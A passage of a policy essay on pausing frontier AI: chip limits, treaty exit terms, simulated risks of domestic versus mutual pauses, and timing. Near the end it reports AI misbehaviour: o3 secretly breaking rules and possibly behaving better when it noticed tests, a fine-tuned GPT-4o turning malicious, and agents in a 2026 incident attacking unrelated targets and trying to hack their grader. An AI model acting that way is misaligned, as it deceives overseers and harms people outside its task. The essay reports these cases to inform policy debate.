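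A limit on chip production would still slow a race after an agreement collapsed. Governments can leave a treaty quickly, but new chip factories usually take years to build, and the most advanced ones depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A country that wanted to race would have to start with roughly the chips it already had. The threat of mutual destruction, by contrast, works only if someone is willing to carry it out in a crisis.

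The obvious objection is that existing chips become more useful as methods improve. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* gives the example of a model that may have originally cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent can now be trained for about $73. The campaign group describes this as a more than 500-fold improvement in training efficiency, though some of the saving presumably comes from cheaper and faster chips. It argues that companies could eventually build superintelligence in the data centers they already have.

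The MIRI draft restricts research for this reason, but research is much harder to inspect than a chip factory. A limit on chips is therefore useful mainly because it removes one of the two ways a secret program could speed up.

Undeclared chips would also matter more under a production limit. A fixed number of hidden chips would soon be a tiny fraction of the total if the declared supply doubled every six months, but they would remain a useful reserve if it stopped growing. Governments would therefore have to combine the limit with a serious search for existing undeclared chips.

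The economic cost would be large. Companies could not expand the services they sell during the pause, and customers would compete for a fixed amount of computing power. China would have particular reason to object if the limit preserved America's larger stock of computing power. Governments could reduce the cost by letting manufacturers make inference-only chips, as Fithian and Holliday suggest. A pause with this exception would limit large training runs more effectively than it would limit AI systems that do research by running existing models.

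### Who decides when a pause ends?

Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which leaves open who would decide when that point has been reached, and how. Finke looked for guidance in earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer, but none of them sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. Some have expiry dates, but the exit terms mostly deal with a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

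A ban on biological weapons can sensibly omit when it will end, because nobody expects to lift it. But most supporters of an AI pause want development to resume eventually. If the agreement doesn't specify when, governments will have to negotiate that question, the most important one, while companies lobby them and chips accumulate.

Finke considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries that caps the compute used in a training run and raises the cap when certain conditions are met. He gives most weight to whether a condition reflects the real danger, then to whether it respects national sovereignty, and then to whether countries can verify it. His ratings show why no single condition is good enough:

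| What would end or relax the limits | Reflects the real danger | Respects sovereignty | Can countries verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High |
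| No stated condition | Medium | Low | High |

**A fixed end date** is simple and unambiguous. But it may come before AI is safe, and companies that expect the limits to end can spend the final months preparing to race. Countries can extend the date, but an extension doesn't guarantee that they will keep participating. The United States and Russia extended New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, by five years in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026.

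**A right to withdraw** makes governments more willing to join. Several treaties let a country leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and in practice each country decides for itself whether that has happened. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave a treaty restricting missile defenses. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many countries still don't accept its withdrawal as valid.

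Omitting a withdrawal clause wouldn't necessarily keep every country in the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit terms unless all the parties agree. But it may be able to leave after a fundamental change in circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks this exception could apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the treaty's members.

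He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because of that same danger. An outsider might obtain enough chips for a frontier training run and start building a data center. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so with a longer notice period, members might still be waiting to withdraw when the outsider was ready to train.

The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice because it is meant more to guard against members leaving to race one another than against a threat from outside the agreement. Both concerns are reasonable, since a short notice period lets members react quickly to an outsider and a long one gives them more warning about a rival member. A treaty could address both by allowing a quick exit only when inspectors confirm that a country outside the agreement is close to the frontier. Either period is useful only if the departing country obeys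 the limits until it leaves.

**Expert judgment** would tie the end of the pause more closely to the danger. Governments could appoint a council to estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the limits, and lift the limits when the difference became small. Finke doubts that governments would give up so much control. One government might care mostly about unemployment while the council cared mostly about extinction, or all the governments might want to take more risk than the council allowed.

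**Safety milestones** leave less to judgment if the tests are good. A developer might have to explain a system's outputs completely, or prove mathematically that it cannot do certain things. But many AI developers treat useful proofs of this kind as out of reach. Practical tests are easier to run, but their results are also easier to misread. In one case Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

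A record without serious incidents would be even weaker evidence. Good behavior by systems below the limit might not show how more capable ones would behave. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident on purpose. That isn't far-fetched, given that one database attributed 211 of the 370 AI incidents it counted in 2025 to malicious actors.

### A first term and its renewal

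Finke recommends a fixed period of five years. During that time, a new international organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and would then need approval from the member countries. If the countries couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

Finke takes the idea partly from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they knew what to restrict. They agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. AI moves too fast for governments to wait like that, so he would start with the limits and postpone only the decision about how to lift them.

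This is a reasonable way to begin without first settling every argument about AI safety. Its weakness is that a government that wants to race can reject every proposal, refuse to extend the agreement and wait for it to expire after five years. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the conditions. That would stop a small country from blocking everyone, but it would not help if America or China refused, since neither would accept being outvoted on this subject.

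Five years is also more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. He suggests that a longer agreement could require faster detection as time passes, or schedule an earlier restart. If the restart comes before a follower has had time to catch up, the follower cannot overtake the leader during the pause, even if inspectors find nothing. With his numbers, the first term would have to be shorter than 12 months. If the countries renewed it after a year, the next would have to be shorter than 8.6 months.

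Short terms would work only if inspectors could establish before each renewal that neither country had advanced. Otherwise the follower could cheat throughout the first term, begin the second nearly level with the leader, and overtake it soon after. Each renewal would also give opponents in both countries a chance to end the pause, as an expiry date would in a domestic law. Terms of about a year might suit the first phase, when inspections are weakest, and governments could lengthen them if inspections improved faster than chips accumulated.

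Finke expects the countries to end the pause by raising the limit on training compute in steps. This would let them test more capable systems before allowing larger ones, and would keep companies from using all their accumulated chips at once. But governments would have to keep inspecting throughout the restart, when a company would gain the most by ignoring the next limit.

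## Which pause should come first?

If a pause lasts a year or less, it makes little difference whether America stops alone or together with China. The risk of catastrophe in Gan's simulations differs by only two percentage points. The order matters a lot for longer pauses, because a leader that stops alone for more than 12 months lets the follower overtake it.

The table gives his figures with and without the assumption that the first country to build AI that dominates top human experts ends the danger from both.

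| Policy | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if each stays dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months, chips serve only customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months, with safety research | 27% | No figure |
| Both pause for 24 months, with safety research | 7% | 79% |

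After a two-year mutual pause, the leader restarts with more chips and far more safety knowledge, and finishes first. The pause looks excellent if the leader can then stop the follower's AI from doing harm, because the follower never goes through the most dangerous stage. It looks poor if the leader can't, because the follower goes through that stage having learned much less about safety.

In that case, what the follower knows about safety matters more than who stopped first. When only the leader pauses for a year, the risk falls from 94% to 62% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's. If the follower's research stays less productive but it adopts half of what the leader learns, the risk falls to 47%. Both figures are well below the 79% risk under a two-year mutual pause without such sharing. A government that doubts its AI could ever disarm a rival's should therefore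 publish its safety research, whichever pause it tries first.

### What a head start costs

A country that pauses alone also uses up the lead that would make a later agreement enforceable. In Gan's main example, inspections can deter cheating at an acceptable cost only if a cheating follower would need at least 6.89 months to catch up. The follower needs 12 months at first, and each month that the leader pauses alone shortens that time by a month. After about five months, it is too late to start an agreement that inspections could enforce at an acceptable cost.

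If the leader pauses first, even briefly, the total pause is shorter. Gan does not test this sequence, but his equations imply that if the leader stops alone for three months before the follower joins, the two can sustain an agreement for only about eight more months. If they had stopped together at the start, they could have sustained it for 18.9 months, almost eight months longer than the leader's solo pause and the agreement combined.

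If America first improved security enough to halve the rate at which China learns from American companies, it could pause alone for about eight months and still leave time to begin an agreement. The risk with a one-year American pause would also fall from 29% to 25%, slightly below the risk with a one-year mutual pause without the extra security. Halving the cost of inspection would raise the limit on a solo pause to about eight and a half months.

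All these figures are subject to the same doubts as Gan's model. They still show a weakness in the usual argument for pausing at home first, which treats a domestic pause as a way to test an international one without any drawbacks.

### Starting at home

The AI Futures Project favors pausing at home first because America can do it without other countries' consent. Chinese companies would have less to copy, and China might adopt similar rules because it also wants development to go safely. Even if it didn't, auditors would gain experience that could help with a later international agreement, and Washington could let companies speed up again if China got too close.

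Some lessons from a domestic pause would not carry over to an international one. The group wants all AI research to be public under an international agreement, but is much less keen on America publishing its research alone. American auditors might therefore spend a year perfecting rules that protect company secrets, then have to negotiate an agreement that makes many of those secrets public.

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave qualified support to a domestic pause. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, between 10% and 90%. He would have chosen a worldwide pause, but he was unsure about partial ones and described one he would probably welcome and one he would not.

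The good one was an American law against training runs larger than those used for the best models at the time. It had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put a convincing limit on the risk. Karnofsky thought this worthwhile even with weak enforcement and no progress abroad, because it would show other countries how seriously America took the danger. The bad one relied on executive orders that the next president would probably cancel. It was enforced unevenly and did not affect chips or training methods. Karnofsky had little confidence in either judgment, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

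By his standard, the Sanders-Casar bill is closer to the good pause, although nobody has shown that the public would support stopping while China continued. A halt that a president ordered alone, which is the quickest way to start at home, would be closer to the bad one.

The main weakness of pausing at home first is that nothing ensures an international agreement will follow. If China keeps developing frontier AI, America has to restart with a smaller lead, and Congress would probably be reluctant to try another pause.

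### Waiting for an agreement

Yudkowsky and PauseAI, in its main demand, call for an international pause, because no country falls behind if all of them stop together. An international agreement is also the only way to get a pause of several years, which Yudkowsky thinks is necessary.

An international agreement may arrive too late. The United States and China have only begun to discuss AI incidents, while 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. A country that refuses to slow down until there is a treaty will, in practice, race until there is one. Yudkowsky wants major powers to say they are willing to halt, but a government can easily say this without meaning it, so the plan also needs some way for governments to prove they are sincere.

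Plan A tries to combine domestic and international controls through a 2029 agreement under which each government regulates its own companies and the other checks that it does. This preserves America's lead and gives inspectors years of practice before the long pause.

The danger is in the years before 2029, because the Automated Coder could easily arrive before the international agreement. The AI Futures Project now suggests starting with a domestic pause, apparently for this reason.

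### Slowing down within the lead

Amodei wants companies to slow down without stopping. In his September essay, he proposed that each frontier company first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their pace, and finally their governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Companies can start before any law passes, and customers would keep getting better models. America would also keep its lead if the slowdown is small enough.

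Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new frontier-advancing model in research on future models, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker. It has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

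Six weeks is a substantial delay for a company but a very short one for a country. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and gaining just one year would take almost nine such delays. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports Casar's reply that slowing down was not enough and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

Amodei objects to a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, which a mutual pause would address. He also argues that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, and he would presumably still hold those views if every country stopped. TheZvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether to pause at all, and deciding which pause comes first wouldn't resolve that.

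### Not slowing down

*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026) describes how the Trump administration treats advanced AI as part of a strategic competition with China and relies on voluntary commitments from companies. The case for this approach is strongest if the risk of catastrophe is low, because delay then mostly means later cures and slower growth. Amodei, who favors slowing down, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

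Some critics in the industry also distrust whoever would be in charge of slowing AI down. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it (Freedom Bunker). Le Pogam also expects rules for frontier companies to favor the ones that can afford the most lawyers. These worries are reasonable for any pause that depends on officials' judgment, but less so for a simple rule that applies equally to every company.

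Racing makes sense only if America can prevent its models from being stolen. 80,000 Hours thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing American models' weights, which would give China more extensive access to them than the US government has. If so, American racing speeds up AI development in both countries. Racing also leaves the government with few good options if the administration has misjudged the risk, because auditors and inspection equipment take time to prepare.

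### Does a paused year make AI safer?

Every argument for a pause assumes that researchers will use the time well. In Gan's simulations, how the time is used matters far more than which pause comes first. When the leader pauses for 12 months, the risk is 29% if the computing power that usually improves capabilities goes to safety research, and 71% if all the chips are used to serve customers. Having the follower pause too changes the risk by only two percentage points.

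The simplest domestic pause, in which all computing serves outside customers, is therefore the least useful, but it is also the one governments could impose with almost no preparation.

Gan's low figures come from an optimistic assumption that a month of research on today's systems is as useful for later, more capable systems as a month of research on those systems would be. In the model, moving half of the company's computing into safety makes safety research run about 2.2 times as fast as usual. After a year of this, the danger at each later level of capability is about 11% of what it would otherwise have been. If research during the pause were only half as useful for later systems, about 33% of the danger would remain.

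Nora Belrose challenged this assumption in 2023. She argued that alignment research, which tries to make AI do what people intend, needs quick feedback from real systems. A pause, she said, would force researchers to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which in her view companies could already align pretty well. She pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study and worked on theory and toy experiments instead. She thought most of that work had proved useless or misleading.

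She also thought that alignment and capabilities were almost inseparable. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers, the main method for turning them into helpful assistants, made them both safer and more useful. If she is right, a rule that stops capabilities research will also stop much of the best safety research.

Amodei now largely agrees with her about 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, and he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. Karnofsky thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models of 2023, so supporters of slowing down disagree about when studying models became worthwhile.

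Research since then gives some support to both sides. In early 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. GPT-4o was not much more capable than GPT-4, the limit proposed in the 2023 letter, so there was still something important to learn from models near that limit. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research reported that extra training had reduced a serious problem in an existing model, cutting the share of tests in which OpenAI's o3 secretly broke rules from 13% to 0.4%.

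The second result also supports Belrose's argument, because the retrained model was more likely to notice that it was being tested. Some of the improvement may have come from the model behaving better when it noticed a test. Researchers may not know whether a fix works on models that are better at spotting tests until they have such a model.

The OpenAI break-ins of July 2026 are evidence of the same kind. As Amodei describes them, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody could have observed this in GPT-4, but now that such agents exist, a company can study them for months without building anything stronger. Amodei fears that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet, which is a good reason to study this one first.

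Belrose's objection is therefore much weaker than it was in 2023, but it still limits how long a single pause can be useful. Researchers would probably learn most in the first months and less later, as they ran out of new behavior to study. Karnofsky suggested alternating small increases in capability with further pauses, perhaps for decades. Each increase would give researchers a new system to study, but this approach would also require an agreement that could survive many restarts, when cheating is most tempting.

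Her objection also affects how a government should write a domestic law. The Sanders-Casar pause, as reported, would forbid even fine-tuning a covered model, and both 2025 experiments depended on that kind of training. A pause that stopped such work could produce the unproductive years she predicted.

### Must an opponent hold four beliefs?

In one online exchange, a researcher wrote that it would probably be bad for America to force its developers to pause unless foreign development also slowed down. A commenter replied that this view requires four beliefs:

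1. Making AI safe is basically easy.
2. Foreign frontier developers are not interested in safety.
3. They would quickly catch up.
4. They are very unlikely to slow down if America does.

The commenter thought only the third was more or less true, and concluded that all four were very unlikely to be true together. The researcher denied that his view depended on them.

He was right. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% if America builds advanced AI first at full speed, 80% if a less careful rival does, and 30% if both pause. If America stops indefinitely and the rival follows with probability q, the risk is

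80% − 50% × q

Stopping is safer than racing only if q, the chance that China follows, is above 40%. Someone who puts that chance at 30% should therefore oppose an indefinite pause, even though a 60% risk is not "easy" and a 30% chance is not "very unlikely".

An opponent doesn't need the first belief, and needs only weaker versions of the second and fourth: that the rival is somewhat less careful and that it probably wouldn't follow. If the rival were just as careful, so that the risk was 60% whoever built AI first, any chance that the rival would follow would be a reason to stop. An opponent could still object to living under a rival's AI, losing the benefits of AI or the sudden progress that might follow a pause, but these objections aren't on the list.

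The third belief matters most, and whether it is true depends on how long the pause lasts. Chinese companies would catch up "quickly" during a five-year halt, but probably not during a three-month one. So the commenter's argument works quite well against people who reject every unilateral pause, however short, but fails against those who reject only an open-ended pause, which is apparently the kind the two were discussing.

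The commenter also built a rough numerical model in which, as the researcher read it, racing raises America's chance of winning from 70% to 75% but cuts the chance of making AI safe from 50% to 25%. Multiplying the two chances gives a 19% chance of a good outcome with a race and 35% without one. The researcher objected that a country which stopped indefinitely would have less than a 70% chance of winning. That is surely true, but with the other numbers unchanged, stopping would still be better unless the country's chance of winning fell below 37.5%. The result depends on how much safer a pause makes AI, so Belrose's objection applies here too.

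### A short halt with an offer to match

America could stop training frontier AI for three months and offer to extend the halt if China stopped too. If China refused, the halt would lapse. A three-month halt would leave America well ahead and show that it was serious more convincingly than another speech would.

The offer would have to be specific. Washington could ask China to list its largest data centers and admit inspectors to count the chips within the three months. In return, Chinese inspectors could get the same access in America to verify the halt. An extension should depend on inspectors arriving, because Gorbachev extended his nuclear test halt several times and got no American halt in return.

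Anthropic's delay resembles this plan, but without the offer. The company will delay training beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment, but the conditions Amodei announced don't include what its rivals do. He described the company's steps hoping they would be useful to others. A government that wants a rival to follow should ask for something more definite.

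The main drawback is that America would lose some of its lead, which could shorten any later agreement considerably. America should therefore make this offer only when it has some private indication that China may accept, or when the danger is close enough that it would want to stop for three months anyway.

### A law that waits for the other side

Congress could instead pass a pause that takes effect only when China accepts the same terms. America would lose nothing while it waited. Guthrie's objection that China is not going to stop would no longer apply, because if China didn't stop, America wouldn't either. American courts have long accepted such laws. In 1892 the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that let the president impose duties once he found that another country was treating American goods unfairly.

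Such a law would also ease Chinese doubts about whether an American president could keep his promises, because Congress would already have taken the hardest votes and the law would be difficult to repeal.

The law should take effect once China has declared its chips and admitted inspectors to its largest data centers, not when it signs an agreement, because a government can sign and then delay inspections for years. The offer should also have a deadline. Otherwise, China could wait until its companies had caught up and then accept.

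A capability test could serve as a second trigger. In Astral Codex Ten's mock debate, the supporter of a pause suggests that America and China build the infrastructure now and agree on a "red line" that would start the pause. They would also agree on "green lines", the methods of control they would need to see before resuming. Governments that reject a pause today might accept one that begins only if AI becomes more dangerous, although they would have to agree on how to measure the danger.

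The law would still need Trump's signature or many Republicans to break with him, and a president who disliked it could refuse to negotiate with China. But Congress could have a draft ready. 80,000 Hours expects that another shocking incident could make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act, and urges people to write good legislation beforehand. A conditional law seems well suited to that situation, because frightened legislators might otherwise pass a unilateral halt with no plan for China.

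### Pacing while the inspectors prepare

America could also slow its companies while engineers develop ways to verify an agreement. If the first country to finish ends the danger, Gan finds a 41% risk under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, compared with 29% under a one-year American halt. If each country stays dangerous until it finishes, the risk is 86% under the minimum shares and 94% under the halt.

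The choice between pacing and halting at home depends partly on what happens after one country wins. A government surely won't know that, so pacing is a reasonable compromise. Pacing also lets researchers test their methods on somewhat stronger models, which partly answers Belrose's objection.

Pacing also uses up the lead, but more slowly. Under the minimum shares, the follower's catch-up time can fall to 4.5 months, which is too short for an agreement in Gan's main example. Pacing can therefore prepare for an agreement only if governments reach one fairly early.

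Preparation can start immediately. The AI Futures Project recommends a pilot in which companies set aside 5% to 20% of their computing for safety research, along with negotiations over what access auditors will have. For an international agreement, it wants governments to develop devices that monitor data-center networks and ways to restrict existing chips to inference. It also wants early action against "dark compute", chips that would escape monitoring under any agreement. Each of these steps would be useful for any route to a pause.

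Moderate pacing at home and a conditional law would work well together. Pacing would give auditors practice without reducing America's lead much, and the law would set out exactly what China must do to get a full American halt. Better security and tighter export controls should accompany both, since 80,000 Hours thinks the controls would strengthen America's position in treaty talks. A unilateral halt would then be available for an emergency.

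### When should it begin?

A government that can stop alone for only a few months has to choose carefully when to stop. The AI Futures Project would start slowing aggressively by roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which it defines as the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. No company would actually test that choice, so officials would have to rely on indirect evidence.

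That evidence suggests the milestone could be near. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without help, and that this outcome is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

The best time to pause also depends on how fast AI progresses after the milestone. Gan's simulations start at the Automated Coder. If the most capable systems follow within 18 months, the leader does best to pause at once. If they take 36 months, it does best to wait almost 15 months. Even then the risk is 49%, compared with 26% for a two-year mutual pause and 10% for a three-year one. Slower progress therefore strengthens the case for seeking an agreement first, and gives negotiators more time to reach one.

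Nobody will know in advance whether progress will be fast or slow. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months, but the forecasts also give a 10% chance that it takes more than 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast. A government that paused at the milestone would have used most of its lead too early if progress turned out to be slow, but one that waited 15 months would probably have missed most of the dangerous period if progress was fast.

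Pausing too late is a worse mistake than pausing too early, since a government that stops too early can usually restart. The AI Futures Project adds that early pacing sets a precedent and builds know-how. It doesn't follow that America should halt today. Some of the group's members think aggressive pacing now would clearly be good and others think it would be neutral or only slightly good, but all support a moderate pilot immediately.

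The conditions in the table below will sometimes conflict. The hardest case is when automated research is months away and a rival is close behind. America could then stop alone only briefly, and should use that time to seek a crude mutual halt in which both countries switch off most of their AI chips. This would be very expensive, but inspectors could verify it without waiting for better equipment.

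| What matters | Situation | Best first step |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | China would need about a year to catch up | Pacing at home, with a halt of up to three months in reserve |
| Lead | China would need less than seven months | A law that takes effect when China joins, and better security |
| Verification | Not ready | Pacing at home while engineers develop it |
| Verification | Ready, and China is willing | A mutual pause, without a domestic halt first |
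| Automated AI research | Probably years away | Pilots, verification work and a conditional law |
| Automated AI research | Months away or already happening | A short domestic halt with an offer to match |
| Intended length | Up to three months | A domestic halt |
| Intended length | Three to 12 months | A mutual pause if possible; a domestic halt of this length may rule out a later agreement |
| Intended length | More than a year | A mutual pause |
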